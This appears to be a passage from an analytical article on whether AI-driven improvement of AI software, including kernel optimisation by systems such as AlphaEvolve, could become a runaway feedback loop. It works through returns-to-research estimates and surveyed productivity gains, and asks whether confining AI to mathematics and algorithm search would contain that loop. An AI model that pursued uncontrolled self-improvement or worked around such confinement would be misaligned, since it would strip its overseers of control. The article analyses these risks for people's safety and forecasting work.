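In a simple example of the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling the efficiency of AI software takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the number of researchers only doubles.

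If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Physical limits would end the process at some point, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

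Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the previous one. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI's central estimates, which Forethought uses, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a type of optimisation) and 1.4 for image recognition. The image-recognition figure could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities a model gains after pretraining. Allowing for those, Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed.

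That range includes both outcomes. It also covers AI software as a whole, whereas faster kernels could supply only a small part of the growth that the model requires. At 40% utilisation, faster code can give at most a 2.5-fold speedup, or about 1.3 doublings, so a feedback loop that improved only kernels would soon reach its limit.

Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. AI software would then become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. Forethought considers that roughly comparable to how much leading AI systems now improve each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

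A runaway loop would also make small leads more valuable. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, so a developer three days ahead of its rival has software about 1% more efficient. In one of Forethought's faster scenarios, the doubling time falls to 4.8 days within a few doublings. A three-day lead would then make the leader's software over 50% more efficient. This assumes that the rival follows the same path three days later and can't copy the leader's work. Cunningham and colleagues also say such an acceleration could open large gaps between companies with similar technical skill.

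### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Past improvements in AI software came while researchers were getting more and more chips. If new ideas need large experiments, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Growing computing power may also have made easy discoveries possible at each new scale, and those would run out if the number of chips stopped growing.

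Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It also argues that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Forethought adds that automated researchers might design better experiments, stop them as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need little computing, such as better instructions for finished models.

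The strength of the replies depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable changes. Similarly, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Training time could also slow the loop, since each new model may take months to train. Forethought argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. A 1% gain would shorten the same run by only about 14 hours, which would barely ease the bottleneck.

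In his own analysis for Epoch AI, Ho thinks that AI software improves about tenfold a year rather than threefold, which makes an explosion look more likely. But if much of that improvement came from using more training compute, earlier models overestimated how much research effort contributed, which makes an explosion look less likely. Overall he leans against one. He still sees about a 15% chance of software improving by a factor of 100,000 in a single year, so he doesn't regard a shortage of compute as a firm barrier.

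His argument is weaker if better data caused most of the progress, as Millidge argues. AI systems might then improve themselves by building better training tasks, without much larger models. That kind of progress would depend little on matrix-multiplication kernels, but an algorithm-discovery system could contribute if someone wrote an evaluator that measured the quality of training data.

### How strong the feedback is now

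Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research plays the same role as Forethought's *r*. They set it to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The slope of the Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training compute is about 6.5. So for each point a new model gains on the index over its predecessor, researchers using it must get at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, more done.

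They then estimate what AI has actually contributed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, engineers surveyed at Anthropic thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

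The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only part of AI research. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported increases of only 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with those figures gives a much weaker feedback loop.

| Increase in productivity over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Loop strength | Increase needed to reach 1 |
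|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |

The result also depends on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, while research effort still grows threefold, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

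In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call these estimates "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. There are signs that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic compared Claude models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did.

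Feedback might also increase Google's 1% saving. At the highest loop strength in the table, 0.56, a lasting 1% saving would eventually grow to 1% / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. That is a little over a week of ordinary algorithmic progress instead of three days. The increase would take time, because researchers would first have to train better models and then make discoveries with them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a stronger view. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei sees evidence that outsiders don't, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making self-improvement its core business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

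In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In the calculation above, that would correspond to AI making researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is far below what Anthropic's engineers report but close to the lower end of METR's survey. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible if engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

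Both men could be right, because people use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. As METR points out, some writers mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In this type of model, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. The near doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore consistent with Amodei's statement, but it doesn't show that the feedback is close to the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth.

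The feedback loop from kernel optimisation is unlikely to keep AI progress accelerating for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts". They give kernels as an example of a part that soon can't be improved much further. A spurt can also end when the parts that AI doesn't improve take up most of the training time (Amdahl's law).

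### Confining AI to mathematics and algorithm search

Some proposals for making AI safer would limit advanced systems to narrow work whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and the search for algorithms. Google's small gain might seem to support these proposals, because if such searches save only 1% of training time, society could keep the discoveries without making AI develop much faster.

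AlphaEvolve's record is weak evidence for this because, although its task is narrow, it relies on a general model, Gemini, to write its code. A rule that allowed AlphaEvolve would also have to allow Google to train and run Gemini. The general model's quality also seems to matter, since Google's search for better compiler rules had better results with a newer Gemini.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev were closer to narrow systems, and neither has a reported effect on language model training time. But both are several years old, so they are weak evidence of what a narrow system could do with today's computing power, or whether one could match AlphaEvolve without a general model.

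The effect also depends on what the system is permitted to work on. A search for faster training code directly affects AI training, while a search for denser arrangements of shapes does not. Limiting which code the system may change would therefore probably matter more than limiting it to "algorithms". Gains from better training methods are not capped the way gains from faster kernels are, and they could speed up AI research much more if people could afford to test the methods at full size.

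Limiting AI to algorithm search might not prevent runaway progress. In the version of the model that separates narrow from broad abilities, self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency depends on AI's ability to improve algorithms, not on its broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in AI's broader abilities. It might have little effect on the wider economy, because the improved models could still be poor at tasks where success is hard to measure.

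A system that only searches for better algorithms could still have broad effects. It might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. If developers then used that method to train general models, limits on the original system would not contain the effects.
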